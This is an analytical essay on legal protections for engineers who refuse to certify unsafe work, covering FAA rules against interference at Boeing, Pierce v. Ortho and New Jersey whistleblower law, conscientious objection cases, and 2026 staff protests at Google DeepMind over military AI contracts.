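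Since January 2022, US law has also required companies that design aircraft or engines to get FAA approval for each new unit member. The FAA considers the candidate's technical knowledge, enforcement record and "good moral character". It has 30 days to decide and can let the candidate start work in the meantime, but the company cannot give the approval itself. A Boeing manager could still look for a more obliging member among the thousand in the unit, though any of them could lose their approval.

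### What investigators found after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its managers' lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

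Business Jet Traveler reports that the committee documented several cases in which unit members knew about problems but did not give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. One raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and the design did not change enough. Boeing also did not disclose a simulator session in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the software, although federal guidelines assume four. No rule required Boeing to share that result, and the committee thought there should be such a rule.

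Unit members may stay silent because they trust their colleagues, so these cases don't prove that anyone pressured them. Surveys are better evidence of pressure. Boeing surveyed its unit members in 2016, while they were certifying the MAX. According to the committee's *Final Committee Report*, 39 per cent of respondents had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. People who felt pressure may have been more likely to respond.

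In 2021 the FAA interviewed 32 of the roughly 1,400 people then in the unit, and 35 per cent, or about 11 people, described pressure or obstacles to being open with the agency. If the FAA chose the 32 at random, the share among all unit members could have been between a fifth and a half. The two surveys asked different questions, so they can't show whether matters improved in between.

The FAA could already penalise a company for such pressure. In August 2020 it proposed penalties of $1.25 million, alleging that Boeing managers had pressed or interfered with unit members in South Carolina (FAA, 2020). Most of the money was for how Boeing had organised the unit.

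Some of the pressure bypassed the unit members and went to FAA managers. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) describes a finding that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing".

### The ban on interference

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Its ban on interference is now section 44742 of Title 49 of the US Code, *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020). The ban applies to supervisors at companies that make transport category aeroplanes, which include airliners.

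A supervisor interferes with a unit member if his conduct is "blatant or egregious", such as threatening or berating her, and a reasonable person would conclude that he meant to influence her work improperly. The FAA's *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024) explains that company duties that conflict with her FAA work also count as interference, whatever the employer's motive. So does reprisal, such as changing her pay, duties or place of work because she reported a concern.

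If this law covered the AI engineer who has completed 300 of her 2,000 test scenarios, her manager could probably still send her a polite email asking her to sign by Friday, because that is neither blatant nor egregious. He would take a bigger risk by also making her responsible for the delivery date, because that company duty would conflict with her judgement of the tests.

The FAA can fine the supervisor personally for retaliation, a penalty that normally falls on the employer. It can also penalise the company under a broader rule against interference, or suspend its right to certify its own work. Suspension would probably be the more serious threat to Boeing, because its aircraft would have to wait for the FAA's own staff to certify them.

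A unit member must promptly report interference to a designated office in her company, which investigates and sends the result to the FAA. The agency's 2024 policy gave the company two business days to pass on an allegation and 30 days to investigate it. The company also had to survey all its unit members anonymously once a year about unreported interference. The policy expired in September 2025, but PolicyRisk's *FAA Refines Aircraft Safety Approval Handbook* lists protection against interference among the contents of the revised order on delegation.

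A Boeing unit member can also contact the FAA directly. Another section of the US Code bars both the company and the FAA from forbidding unit members to communicate with FAA staff. It also requires the agency to assign advisers to unit members at large manufacturers, so those at Boeing should know whom to call.

Section 44742 does not entitle her to compensation or reinstatement. If Boeing dismissed her, she would have to use a separate aviation whistleblower law, which Congress extended to manufacturers' employees in the same 2020 Act. That law protects people who report safety violations and doesn't mention refusing to sign. It might still protect her, because a unit member who records that an aircraft breaks the rules has arguably reported a violation just by doing her job.

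### How the FAA has enforced it

*FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, examined 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had passed to the FAA. It found that the FAA had closed only 14 of them, after an average of 335 days, though the agency's own timetable allowed 75. The other 20 had been open for more than 454 days on average.

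Boeing caused some of the delay. It used to take almost six months to tell the FAA about an allegation. It cut this to a week in 2023 but kept leaving out details the agency needed.

The FAA also changed how final inspections were scheduled, which probably did more to reduce pressure on unit members than the threat of a fine. The agency had taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, and its managers said that unit members were most likely to face pressure at this last inspection. Boeing had been able to present an aircraft at any time, which could leave a unit member too little time to inspect it before delivery. The FAA required Boeing to schedule inspections instead, which removed one of the main occasions for pressure.

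The clearest public case came in September 2025, when the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 against Boeing. A unit member had decided that a 737 MAX did not meet the standards, but an employee outside the unit pressed the member to sign off on it so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The engineer's dispute over a targeting model is close to this one, except that the unit member had a standard to cite.

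The fines also covered hundreds of quality violations at two factories, two unairworthy aircraft that Boeing had presented for certificates, and conduct connected with the panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024. The FAA did not announce how much of the total was for the pressure. Boeing paid in full in January 2026, though the payment became public only in September, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026).

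Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had led an investigation of Boeing, said the company could absorb such fines as "the cost of doing business". Boeing's 2024 revenue of about $66.5 billion supports his point, since the company took in the amount of the fine roughly every 25 minutes. The FAA said it had used its maximum penalty authority, so Congress would have had to raise the limit to allow a larger fine.

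The company paid, and the FAA announced no penalty for the employee who had applied the pressure. The personal ban covers only supervisors, and the employee may not have been one. No fine against an individual supervisor under section 44742 appears to have become public in the law's first six years, so the personal ban, its most distinctive provision, remains untested.

Two weeks after proposing the fines, the FAA began letting Boeing issue some 737 MAX and 787 certificates again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. Unit members therefore returned to the inspection where FAA managers had thought they were most likely to be pressured.

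### Retaliation through pay and assignments

In 2021 Boeing tried to make its unit members more independent by separating the unit's administration from the company's design engineers and business divisions. The expert panel, which held more than 250 interviews and analysed seven surveys, concluded in February 2024 that this had reduced the opportunities for interference. But it found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the furlough rankings that Boeing uses to help decide whom to send home when work is short.

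Some unit members told the panel that their managers had begun to treat them differently, or had given them assignments they hadn't asked for, after concerns about interference came up. Some engineers still answered to their old supervisors despite the reorganisation. A unit member's company supervisor, who had power over her pay and career, also helped assess her work for the FAA. Because the panel relied mainly on interviews, its report is better evidence of how managers could retaliate than of how often they did.

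Two months later the engineers' union, SPEEA (2024), said it was fighting retaliation cases "on a regular basis". In the case it publicised, two unit members received poor performance reviews after insisting that Boeing redo some of its analysis. Boeing said its own investigation had found no retaliation. A poor review is hard to challenge because the manager can nearly always find another reason for it, and bans on threats or harassment don't cover it.

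The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone (FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024)). In March 2026 the agency introduced annual ethics training for unit members, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Rolls Out Mandatory Ethics Training for Aviation Teams* (2026). The training may help them recognise interference, but it doesn't change who sets their pay.

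### Whether anyone has this role for military AI

The aviation system works, to the extent that it does, because a unit member can compare an aircraft with written rules and an approved design. Her authority to sign comes from the government, and an airliner cannot enter service without its certificate. The regulator that backs her doesn't buy the aircraft and loses nothing if it arrives late. The hypothetical AI engineer has none of these advantages.

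| | Boeing unit member | Engineer at an AI supplier |
|---|---|---|
| What she checks against | Aviation rules and the approved design | Usually her company's own test plan |
| Who authorises her to sign | The FAA | Her employer |
| Who can sign instead | Another authorised person | Anyone her employer chooses |
| Who can penalise interference with her judgement | The FAA | Nobody, unless another law applies |

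Nobody appears to hold a comparable role for AI models delivered to the US military. The officials who test and approve models for the Department of War are its own staff, so they work for the customer. The nearest private equivalent is probably in cloud computing, where accredited outside firms test many services against published security requirements before federal agencies use them. These assessors aren't employed by the company they examine, although it usually pays them. But they check matters such as encryption and access controls, so they could properly pass a service whose model consistently mistakes civilian vehicles for weapons.

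The Department could create the role by authorising engineers at its suppliers to certify models on its behalf. It would first need a standard, since an engineer can't certify that a model complies with a test plan her manager can shorten. It would also have to limit its own power to withdraw her authority. The FAA may withdraw a unit member's approval at any time and for any reason it considers appropriate, and she can appeal within the agency but cannot go to court. If the Department had the same power, an official under orders to deploy models faster could remove an engineer who insisted on running the other 1,700 scenarios.

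An independent regulator would have less reason to remove her, but it might still overrule her. FAA staff told the expert panel that, in some cases, Boeing and FAA managers had agreed to overturn decisions by unit members and the FAA team overseeing them, without consulting either group.

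## A physician who refused to test a drug

In 1975 Grace Pierce, a physician at Ortho Pharmaceutical in New Jersey, refused to help move a children's medicine towards trials on patients because nobody knew whether it was safe. She did not claim to know that it was harmful. A Boeing engineer who refuses to certify an aircraft can cite the aviation rule it breaks, but Pierce had no such rule. No other decided case seems as close to the AI engineer's dispute over 1,700 untested scenarios. Pierce lost her lawsuit, but it changed New Jersey law for later employees.

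### The saccharin dispute

Ortho was developing a liquid form of loperamide, a diarrhoea drug, for infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, an artificial sweetener that some scientists suspected of causing cancer. According to *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corporation* (New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, 1979), the saccharin concentration was apparently 44 times what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed in a soft drink. But the agency seemed to have no limit for saccharin in medicines, and the formula had apparently been sold in Europe.

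Pierce directed research on Ortho's therapeutic drugs, and her duties included setting procedures for testing their safety. She was the only physician on the loperamide team. On 6 March 1975 the whole team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States and that a version with less saccharin would take about three months to develop. By the end of the month everyone except Pierce had agreed to go ahead with the original formula, apparently after a directive from the marketing division.

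Ortho next had to ask the FDA for permission to test the drug on people, and the agency would have 30 days to refuse. On 9 May Pierce told her supervisor, Samuel Pasquale, also a physician, that continuing would break the Hippocratic oath as she understood it. He took her off the project and asked her to choose another. By her account, he later told her that she faced demotion, that senior colleagues considered her unpromotable, and that she could not work with marketing staff. She said he had never criticised her this way before. She resigned on 17 June and sued, arguing that Ortho had in effect dismissed her.

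### A new exception that did not help her

The trial judge threw out the case because Pierce was an at-will employee. He said that, at most, she had lost her job over "a conflict in a medical viewpoint". The appeal judges wanted a full trial, but six of the seven justices of the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled for Ortho without one in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980).

They first rewrote the rule that the trial judge had applied. Justice Pollock, for the majority, held that an employer may not dismiss someone for refusing an act that would violate "a clear mandate of public policy". Such a mandate could come from legislation, regulations or court decisions, and sometimes from a professional code of ethics. He quoted a law professor's example of an engineer who will lose his job unless he falsifies data or approves a product that fails minimum standards. The AI engineer would be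 in that position if her manager told her to record the missing scenarios as passed.

Pierce was not in that position, and her testimony weakened her case. When Ortho's lawyer asked whether she had thought the formula unsafe, she answered "No. I didn't know", and called saccharin controversial. Her lawyer conceded that Pierce would not call experts to show it was dangerous. Pollock concluded that two doctors had disagreed about a debatable risk, and he found no public policy against researching a controversial drug that might help people.

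The Hippocratic oath did not give Pierce a clear mandate of public policy for refusing the work. Justice Pollock thought its promise never to do harm to anyone was too general to forbid laboratory work and an application to the FDA, which had to review the drug before any patient could take it. He said the case would be "far different" if the FDA had refused permission and Ortho had insisted on human tests anyway.

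The majority also feared "chaos" if a single doctor could decide by conscience whether a project should continue. Pollock added that nothing in his opinion restricted an employee's right to refuse work she believed unethical. Under the ruling, however, Pierce's employer could still dismiss her for using that right.

### Pashman's dissent

Justice Pashman accepted the new rule but thought it unfair to announce it and then deny Pierce a chance to meet it. She had prepared her case before the rule existed, so she had little reason to search for the most specific code available. He found several codes that she might have used at a trial. Under the 1975 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, an international code on medical research, doctors should stay out of research on people unless they are satisfied that the hazards are predictable. That standard comes close to the AI engineer's view that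 she should not sign while nobody knows how the model behaves in smoke. But it would have been an awkward source for Pierce, because doctors adopted that version in October 1975, four months after she resigned.

Pashman also pointed out that Pierce had not tried to stop the project. Ortho gave her work to other people and carried on, so protecting her job would not have given her a veto. He did not think the FDA's review made her judgement unnecessary, because the agency might never learn that a safer formula was three months away. He asked whether she should have waited to object until the first infant was in front of her.

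He was right about the veto. A court could have stopped Ortho from punishing Pierce without deciding whether saccharin was safe, and Ortho's first response, moving her to other work, suggests that the company could have accepted such a rule. The majority's worry about choosing between experts is harder to dismiss. In 2000 the US government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens, after research indicated that it caused tumours in rats by a process that does not apply to people. Pierce's caution may still have been reasonable on the evidence of 1975, but a jury deciding then which doctor was right could easily have been wrong.

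### What the legislatures did

Most states now recognise some public-policy exception, but New York's highest court declined to create one in 1983 and left the matter to the legislature, which passed a narrow whistleblower law the next year. New Jersey's legislators built on Pierce's case with the Conscientious Employee Protection Act of 1986, which a state senator called the most far-reaching whistleblower statute in the country.

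The Act covers refusals as well as reports. Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Retaliatory action prohibited* (2023), an employer may not punish someone who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" a practice that she reasonably believes is unlawful, fraudulent, criminal, or incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy on health, safety, welfare or the environment. Neither California's refusal rule nor the text of the federal contractor bill makes this allowance for reasonable mistakes.

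For an AI engineer in New Jersey, the clause on fraud may be the most useful. It covers deception that she reasonably believes may defraud a customer or a government body. If her company's sign-off form implied that the team had finished its tests, the Act would probably protect her for refusing to sign it, even if a court later decided that the customer had understood the form correctly. If the form accurately said that the team had finished 300 of 2,000 tests, she would again need to find a clear mandate.

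New York has since gone further. Its old law protected a worker only if her employer had actually broken a rule and thereby endangered the public. The amended section 740 of the Labor Law took effect on 26 January 2022. According to the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, an employee may now refuse to take part in a practice that she reasonably believes either is unlawful or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". If she refuses because of the danger, she does not have to identify a law, policy or code.

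As written, this right to refuse is stronger than what most AI company staff have elsewhere in the United States, and it also covers many independent contractors. A worker who wins before a jury can get her job back, lost pay and, if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously, punitive damages. But if her claim had no basis, the court can order her to pay the company's legal costs.

The New York engineer would still have to show that her fear was reasonable, and her company could dispute the danger, as it could under the federal contractor statute, which uses the same phrase. Pierce might have struggled under this law because she testified that she did not know whether the formula was unsafe.

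Employers can also argue that an evaluator hired to find safety problems is only doing her job, not blowing the whistle, when she objects to a release. New York's statute rules out this argument by protecting employees "whether or not within the scope" of their duties. New Jersey's Supreme Court rejected it in 2015, in a case about a clinical trials director who said Ethicon, a maker of surgical products, had dismissed him for urging recalls. WHYY's *‘Watchdog employees’ protected under NJ whistleblower law, high court rules* quotes his lawyer as saying the decision reaffirmed protection for all workers.

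### When a standard is clear enough

New Jersey judges still use Pierce's case to decide what counts as a clear mandate under the 1986 Act. An employee only needs to reasonably believe that her company has violated the mandate, but a judge must first find that the mandate exists.

Myron Mehlman, the head of toxicology at the oil company Mobil, met that requirement with an industry guideline. In September 1989 he gave a talk in Tokyo to managers of Mobil's Japanese subsidiary. By his account, one of them told him the company's regular petrol contained more than 5 per cent benzene, which can cause leukaemia. Mehlman told them to reduce the benzene or stop selling the petrol. Mobil suspended him within days of his return and dismissed him in November, saying he had used company resources for his wife's publishing business. A jury did not believe this explanation and awarded him almost $7 million.

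No Japanese law limited benzene in petrol at the time, but an association of oil companies in Japan had adopted a guideline of less than 5 per cent, and its members treated it as binding. In *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (1998), four of the six New Jersey Supreme Court justices who heard the case held that the guideline had much the same effect as government regulation and that, together with the scientific evidence and other rules on benzene, it made a clear mandate.

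The court also refused to limit the Act to dangers inside New Jersey. An employee there can claim protection for objecting to something that threatens people in another country, as long as she can identify a clear mandate. This would help an engineer worried about bus passengers abroad, because the federal statute on defence contractors may not count them as part of the "public".

Mehlman's victory may be hard to repeat. Mobil denied that its petrol exceeded the limit but did not dispute that petrol above the limit was dangerous, so the judges did not have to choose between rival toxicologists. A company defending the release of an AI model would presumably bring its own experts. The two dissenting justices thought a private association could set company policy but not public policy, and they compared Mehlman to Pierce because, in their view, both had objected to conduct that no clear rule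 forbade.

An anaesthetist, Sanford Klein, had less success when he refused an assignment to a hospital's radiology department because he thought the arrangements there endangered patients. His employer then suspended his clinical work for several days and had colleagues observe him when he returned, according to *Klein v. University of Medicine and Dentistry of New Jersey* (2005). The New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, ruled against him, saying that the Act does not protect someone who "simply disagrees" with how a hospital runs a department, provided the hospital operates it lawfully and ethically.

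### Can a professional code supply the standard?

Pollock allowed for claims based on professional codes, but he excluded codes that serve only the profession's own interests. Judges have since been most willing to rely on a code when it supports an existing law. In 1982 a New Jersey court allowed a pharmacist to sue after he objected to closing his counter while the surrounding grocery store stayed open, which left prescription drugs unattended. He could cite state statutes and regulations as well as the pharmacists' code of ethics.

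A professional code was not enough to protect James Hitesman, a nurse at a New Jersey nursing home. In January 2008 he noticed that several staff and many patients had similar respiratory and stomach symptoms. He complained to managers and health officials, and later gave partly redacted records to a television station. The home dismissed him, citing patient confidentiality. Hitesman relied on the American Nurses Association's code, which requires nurses to act on "questionable practice", and on two of the home's policy documents.

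In *James Hitesman v. Bridgeway, Inc* (2014), a majority of the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a code must set a standard for the employer's conduct and distinguish acceptable from unacceptable practice. The nursing code covered when Hitesman should speak up, but neither it nor the nursing home's policies specified how a nursing home should control infections. Official guidance on infection control existed, but Hitesman had not put it in evidence. One justice would still have let the jury's verdict stand, partly because of that guidance.

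An AI engineer's claim based on the software engineering code of ethics would probably fail under the reasoning in Hitesman's case. The code, which the Association for Computing Machinery and the IEEE Computer Society adopted in 1999, states that engineers should approve software only if they have a "well-founded belief" that it is safe and "passes appropriate tests". But it sets duties for engineers, not for the companies that employ them, and it doesn't specify whether 300 tests are appropriate or 2,000.

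Codes for licensed engineers have more force because many states have written similar duties into their licensing regulations. A licensed engineer who signs off on work that violates those rules can lose her licence, so if she refuses, she can cite a regulation as well as her profession's ideals. Few people who test AI models hold such a licence. The body that runs the national licensing exams dropped its software engineering exam after 2019 because so few candidates took it.

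New Jersey's legislature has named codes of ethics as a source of law only in health care, where a 1997 amendment lets licensed health professionals object to patient care that violates "any professional code of ethics". Even then, the code must govern what the employer does, as Hitesman's case shows.

### What an AI evaluator would have to show

Suppose the engineer works in New Jersey, and her company calls an equally qualified evaluator who testifies that he would have signed after 300 passes. A judge following Pierce's case would treat this as a difference of opinion and probably dismiss the claim. The engineer could reply that her tests left out smoke and darkness, but the evaluator might answer that the military does not plan to use the model in those conditions.

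She would have a much better chance with a written standard that both evaluators recognised. If the companies that supply targeting models had agreed to test each one in smoke and darkness before delivery, and treated the agreement as binding, she could argue from Mehlman's case that it amounted to public policy. No such agreement appears to exist. Her company's plan for 2,000 scenarios is a weaker basis, because it looks more like the nursing home's policies than an industry limit. A company plan can count if it puts a public rule into practice. In 1994 a New Jersey shop teacher successfully relied on a school safety guide that implemented state ventilation regulations.

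The engineer can fairly argue that one part of Pollock's reasoning does not apply to her. He was willing to leave the saccharin question to Ortho partly because the FDA could still stop the trial. No independent regulator reviews her model or sets an accuracy standard for it. The lack of oversight is a good reason for a legislature to protect her refusal, but it may not persuade a court, because the judge would want her to cite a regulatory standard and none exists.

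## Refusal on grounds of conscience, from arms factories to Google DeepMind

Grace Pierce said that working on the saccharin formula would break her oath as a doctor, but the judges treated her refusal as a medical opinion. Conscientious objection laws exist for people whose objection is plainly moral. They may protect a pacifist who refuses all work on target identification, but they do little for the engineer, who objects to releasing a model that hasn't been adequately tested.

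### Objecting to every war or only to one

During the Vietnam War, the US draft law exempted men whose "religious training and belief" made them object to "war in any form". These men usually did two years of civilian work or served in noncombat roles. The Supreme Court interpreted the religious requirement broadly. In *Welsh v. United States* (1970), it overturned the conviction of Elliott Welsh, who had crossed out a reference to religious training on his application form. According to the leading opinion, he held his moral objection to killing as strongly as other men held religious beliefs.

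The Court was much stricter about "war in any form". Guy Gillette would have fought to defend the United States or to keep the peace for the United Nations, but he thought the Vietnam War unjust. Louis Negre, whose case the Court decided at the same time, believed that his Catholic faith required him to judge each war separately. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), eight of the nine justices held that neither man qualified. They doubted that officials could fairly assess objections to a particular war, which often mix moral and political judgements. They added that such an objection may disappear when events change.

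The draft ended in 1973, but a volunteer who seeks discharge as a conscientious objector must still oppose all war. Many of the AI staff who protested in 2026 would fail that test, because they accept some military uses of AI and reject others. The engineer is even more selective than Gillette, since she objects only to one model in its present state.

### The man who would not make tank turrets

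Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, made sheet steel at an Indiana foundry owned by Blaw-Knox. When the company closed his department, it moved him to one that built turrets for tanks. After finding that every remaining department made weapons, he asked the company to lay him off. It refused, so he quit, and Indiana denied him unemployment benefit.

In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled for Thomas by eight votes to one, even though he said he could in good conscience make steel that somebody else might turn into weapons, and another Jehovah's Witness at the plant saw nothing wrong with making turrets. The Court held that judges should not ask whether the line he drew was reasonable. A sincere religious belief qualified even if it was inconsistent or other members of his faith did not share it.

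Thomas won unemployment benefits from the state, but the ruling did not require Blaw-Knox, which was not a party to the case, to take him back or find him other work. The Court also limited its reasoning to religion, so a secular pacifist would have had to rely on Indiana's rules about what counts as a good reason for leaving a job.

Many people who build general-purpose AI are in the position of a steelmaker whose steel may be used in weapons. A researcher who makes a model better at reading photographs also makes it better at reading drone footage. The Court could let Thomas decide for himself which work his conscience ruled out because only unemployment benefit depended on it. An employer that has to reassign staff to accommodate an objector has more reason to dispute that decision.

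### Religious accommodation after Groff

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers with at least 15 staff to accommodate an employee's religious practice unless this would cause "undue hardship". For decades many courts excused employers from any accommodation that cost more than a trivial amount.

Gerald Groff, an evangelical Christian who delivered post in rural Pennsylvania, would not work on Sundays. After the Postal Service began delivering Amazon parcels on Sundays, it disciplined him for missing shifts, and he resigned in 2019 because he expected to be dismissed. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an employer who refuses a religious accommodation must show that granting it would impose a substantial burden in the context of its whole business. Colleagues' dislike of a person's religion does not count towards that burden. The Court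 sent the case back to the lower courts to apply this test.

The ruling should help a pacifist at a large AI company, which could probably move him from a defence project to a consumer product at modest cost. It would help him much less at a small firm that sells only targeting software, which would have no other work to give him.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, borrowed the draft cases' approach. Its regulation covers moral or ethical beliefs about right and wrong, even without belief in God, if a person sincerely holds them "with the strength of traditional religious views". Lifelong pacifism could well qualify. An employee who refuses a Department of War project because he distrusts the current administration probably has no claim, because political objections do not qualify.

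The engineer has no claim either. In *Fallon v. Mercy Catholic Medical Center* (2017), a federal appeals court considered a hospital worker who had refused a flu vaccine because he thought it might do more harm than good. He called this a matter of conscience, but the court held that his belief was medical, not religious. Similarly, the engineer's belief that 300 scenarios are too few is technical rather than religious, however strongly she holds it.

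### Hospital conscience clauses

American hospital staff have a more specific right to refuse. In 1972 a federal judge ordered a Catholic hospital in Montana to let a doctor sterilise a patient, and in January 1973 *Roe v. Wade* established a constitutional right to abortion. Congress responded that year with the first of the Church Amendments, named after Senator Frank Church of Idaho. They bar hospitals that receive certain federal funds from punishing staff for refusing to assist with an abortion or sterilisation because of "religious beliefs or moral convictions". They also protect staff who have performed these procedures.

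Congress went further in 1974, when it established that nobody has to assist with any part of a health programme or research activity funded by the federal health department if doing so would violate their religious or moral convictions. A scientist on a federally funded medical study can therefore refuse work on moral grounds, whether or not it involves abortion. Congress does not appear to have given the same right to scientists whose research the Department of War funds.

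Enforcement is weak. Catherina Cenzon-DeCarlo, a nurse in New York, said that Mount Sinai Hospital made her assist with an abortion in 2009 despite her known objection. A federal appeals court held the following year that the Church Amendments did not let her sue. She had to rely on the health department, whose main sanction is withholding funds.

The amendments do not require an objector or her hospital to arrange cover. A separate law from 1986 requires most hospitals with emergency departments to stabilise emergency patients, so in practice a hospital may need willing staff on duty. Britain's Abortion Act 1967 lets staff refuse to "participate" in an abortion, but explicitly not when treatment is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. Britain's medical regulator also expects an objecting doctor to make sure the patient can see someone else.

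In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled on the right to refuse to participate in abortions under the Abortion Act 1967. Mary Doogan and Concepta Wood, two Catholic midwives who coordinated a labour ward in Glasgow, did not want to supervise or support colleagues who carried out abortions. The court held that the right covers only "hands-on" involvement, so they could refuse to take part in the procedure but not to draw up the staff rota. A similar rule for AI might cover a pacifist who is told to train a model on pictures of targets, but probably not a researcher who improves the underlying general model.

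Italy shows what happens when objectors are in the majority. Its 1978 abortion law lets health staff opt out but still requires hospitals to provide abortions. By 2016, about 71 per cent of gynaecologists had registered as objectors, and roughly 40 per cent of hospitals with suitable departments performed no abortions. The health ministry argued that the willing doctors could cope because they each performed fewer than two abortions a week on average, but a national average is a poor guide to conditions at a hospital with no willing doctor.

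In a 2020 study of Italian regions, Tommaso Autorino, Francesco Mattioli and Letizia Mencarini found that where more gynaecologists objected to performing abortions, more women travelled to another region and waiting times were longer. Other regional differences may explain part of this. The European Committee of Social Rights found Italy in breach of the treaty it monitors over access to abortion. In a later decision, it also found that doctors who did not object suffered disadvantages at work.

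An AI company could face the same problem on a smaller scale. If most of its experienced evaluators refused military work, the few who remained would have less time to test each military model. A right of conscience without a duty to provide cover for objectors could therefore leave those models less well tested than before.

### The Google letters of 2026

Few AI staff have an individual right to refuse, so they have mostly worked together to try to change their companies' policies. In 2018 roughly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google gave up the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. Its parent company, Alphabet, removed that promise from its ethics guidelines in February 2025.

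Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, organised the first of two appeals in 2026. In late February, as the Department of War was pressing Anthropic to accept its terms, he collected about 250 signatures on a private petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes also writing a 25-page proposal for contract limits and oversight, which he sent to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis passed it to policy staff, who by Turner's account did nothing with it before Google signed its own deal.

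More than 600 Google employees, some of them directors and vice presidents, signed the second letter, which asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work. It said that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). The objection about centralizing power is moral and would apply even to a perfect model, while the one about mistakes concerns safety. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* quotes the employees' argument that rejecting classified work was the "only way to guarantee" that Google did not become associated with harmful uses.

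Google signed within days. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract allows "any lawful government purpose", including mission planning and weapons targeting. A Google spokeswoman said the company was proud to support national security and still believed AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". But that belief is not a term of the contract, and Fortune (2026) quotes Turner as saying that Google had accepted it "can't veto usage".

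The 2026 letters achieved less than the 2018 petition. Current and former employees told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power. The Department could also have easily replaced Google, because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had by then accepted similar terms.

### The DeepMind union and the right to refuse

DeepMind's London staff then tried to organise a union. In early May the Communication Workers Union and a second union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them as representatives of at least 1,000 people. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that 98 per cent of the Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind who voted favoured the request. The vote excluded staff who had not joined the union, so it does not show how much support the campaign has in the whole office.

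The staff want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore its promise about weapons, and create an independent ethics body. They also want each employee to have the right to refuse on moral grounds to contribute to a project. The last demand is the most modest, since Google could grant it and keep all its contracts.

Google rejected voluntary recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks through ACAS, a public body that mediates in employment disputes. The talks failed, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order a ballot and require an employer to recognise a union that wins it. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) quotes a union official's complaint that managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff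 on both sides. According to Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026), the company had also begun letting another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after a change in the law.

In early December 2026, DeepMind's staff had no ballot date and no right to refuse. Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the union would represent 1,200 staff. Employees told her that DeepMind's lawyers were arguing that a union could bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, not over which technologies staff work on.

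The lawyers are largely right about what a union can force an employer to discuss. Under the compulsory procedure, recognition covers pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to add other subjects. Google could therefore decline to negotiate about conscience even if the unions won the ballot. If Google agreed to a right to refuse, employees could enforce it in court only once it became part of their individual employment contracts.

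Staff could also threaten to stop work. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* describes plans for "research strikes", in which staff would withhold work expected to improve products such as Gemini, Google's AI model. British law protects strikers only if the dispute is mainly about matters such as their terms of employment, so it does not protect a strike against government policy.

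The DeepMind staff's demand for an individual right may help them show that theirs is an employment dispute. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to apartheid South Africa. In *BBC v Hearn* the Court of Appeal blocked the action because it was not a dispute about employment terms. But Lord Denning suggested that the result might have been different if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts, which is the kind of term the DeepMind staff are asking for. This approach is uncertain because a judge in a later case warned that a union cannot turn a political dispute into an employment dispute just by demanding a new clause.

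### What British law already offers

If the engineer and her pacifist colleague both worked in London, British law would protect them differently, starting with what each tells the manager.

The whistleblowing provisions of the Employment Rights Act 1996 protect a worker who discloses information if she reasonably believes that it shows a danger to anyone's health or safety and that disclosing it is in the public interest. The danger can be abroad, so the engineer could rely on the risk to bus passengers in another country, whom the US contractor statute may not cover. Telling her employer counts as disclosure. She would lose the protection if the disclosure were a crime, as sharing classified results might be under the Official Secrets Act.

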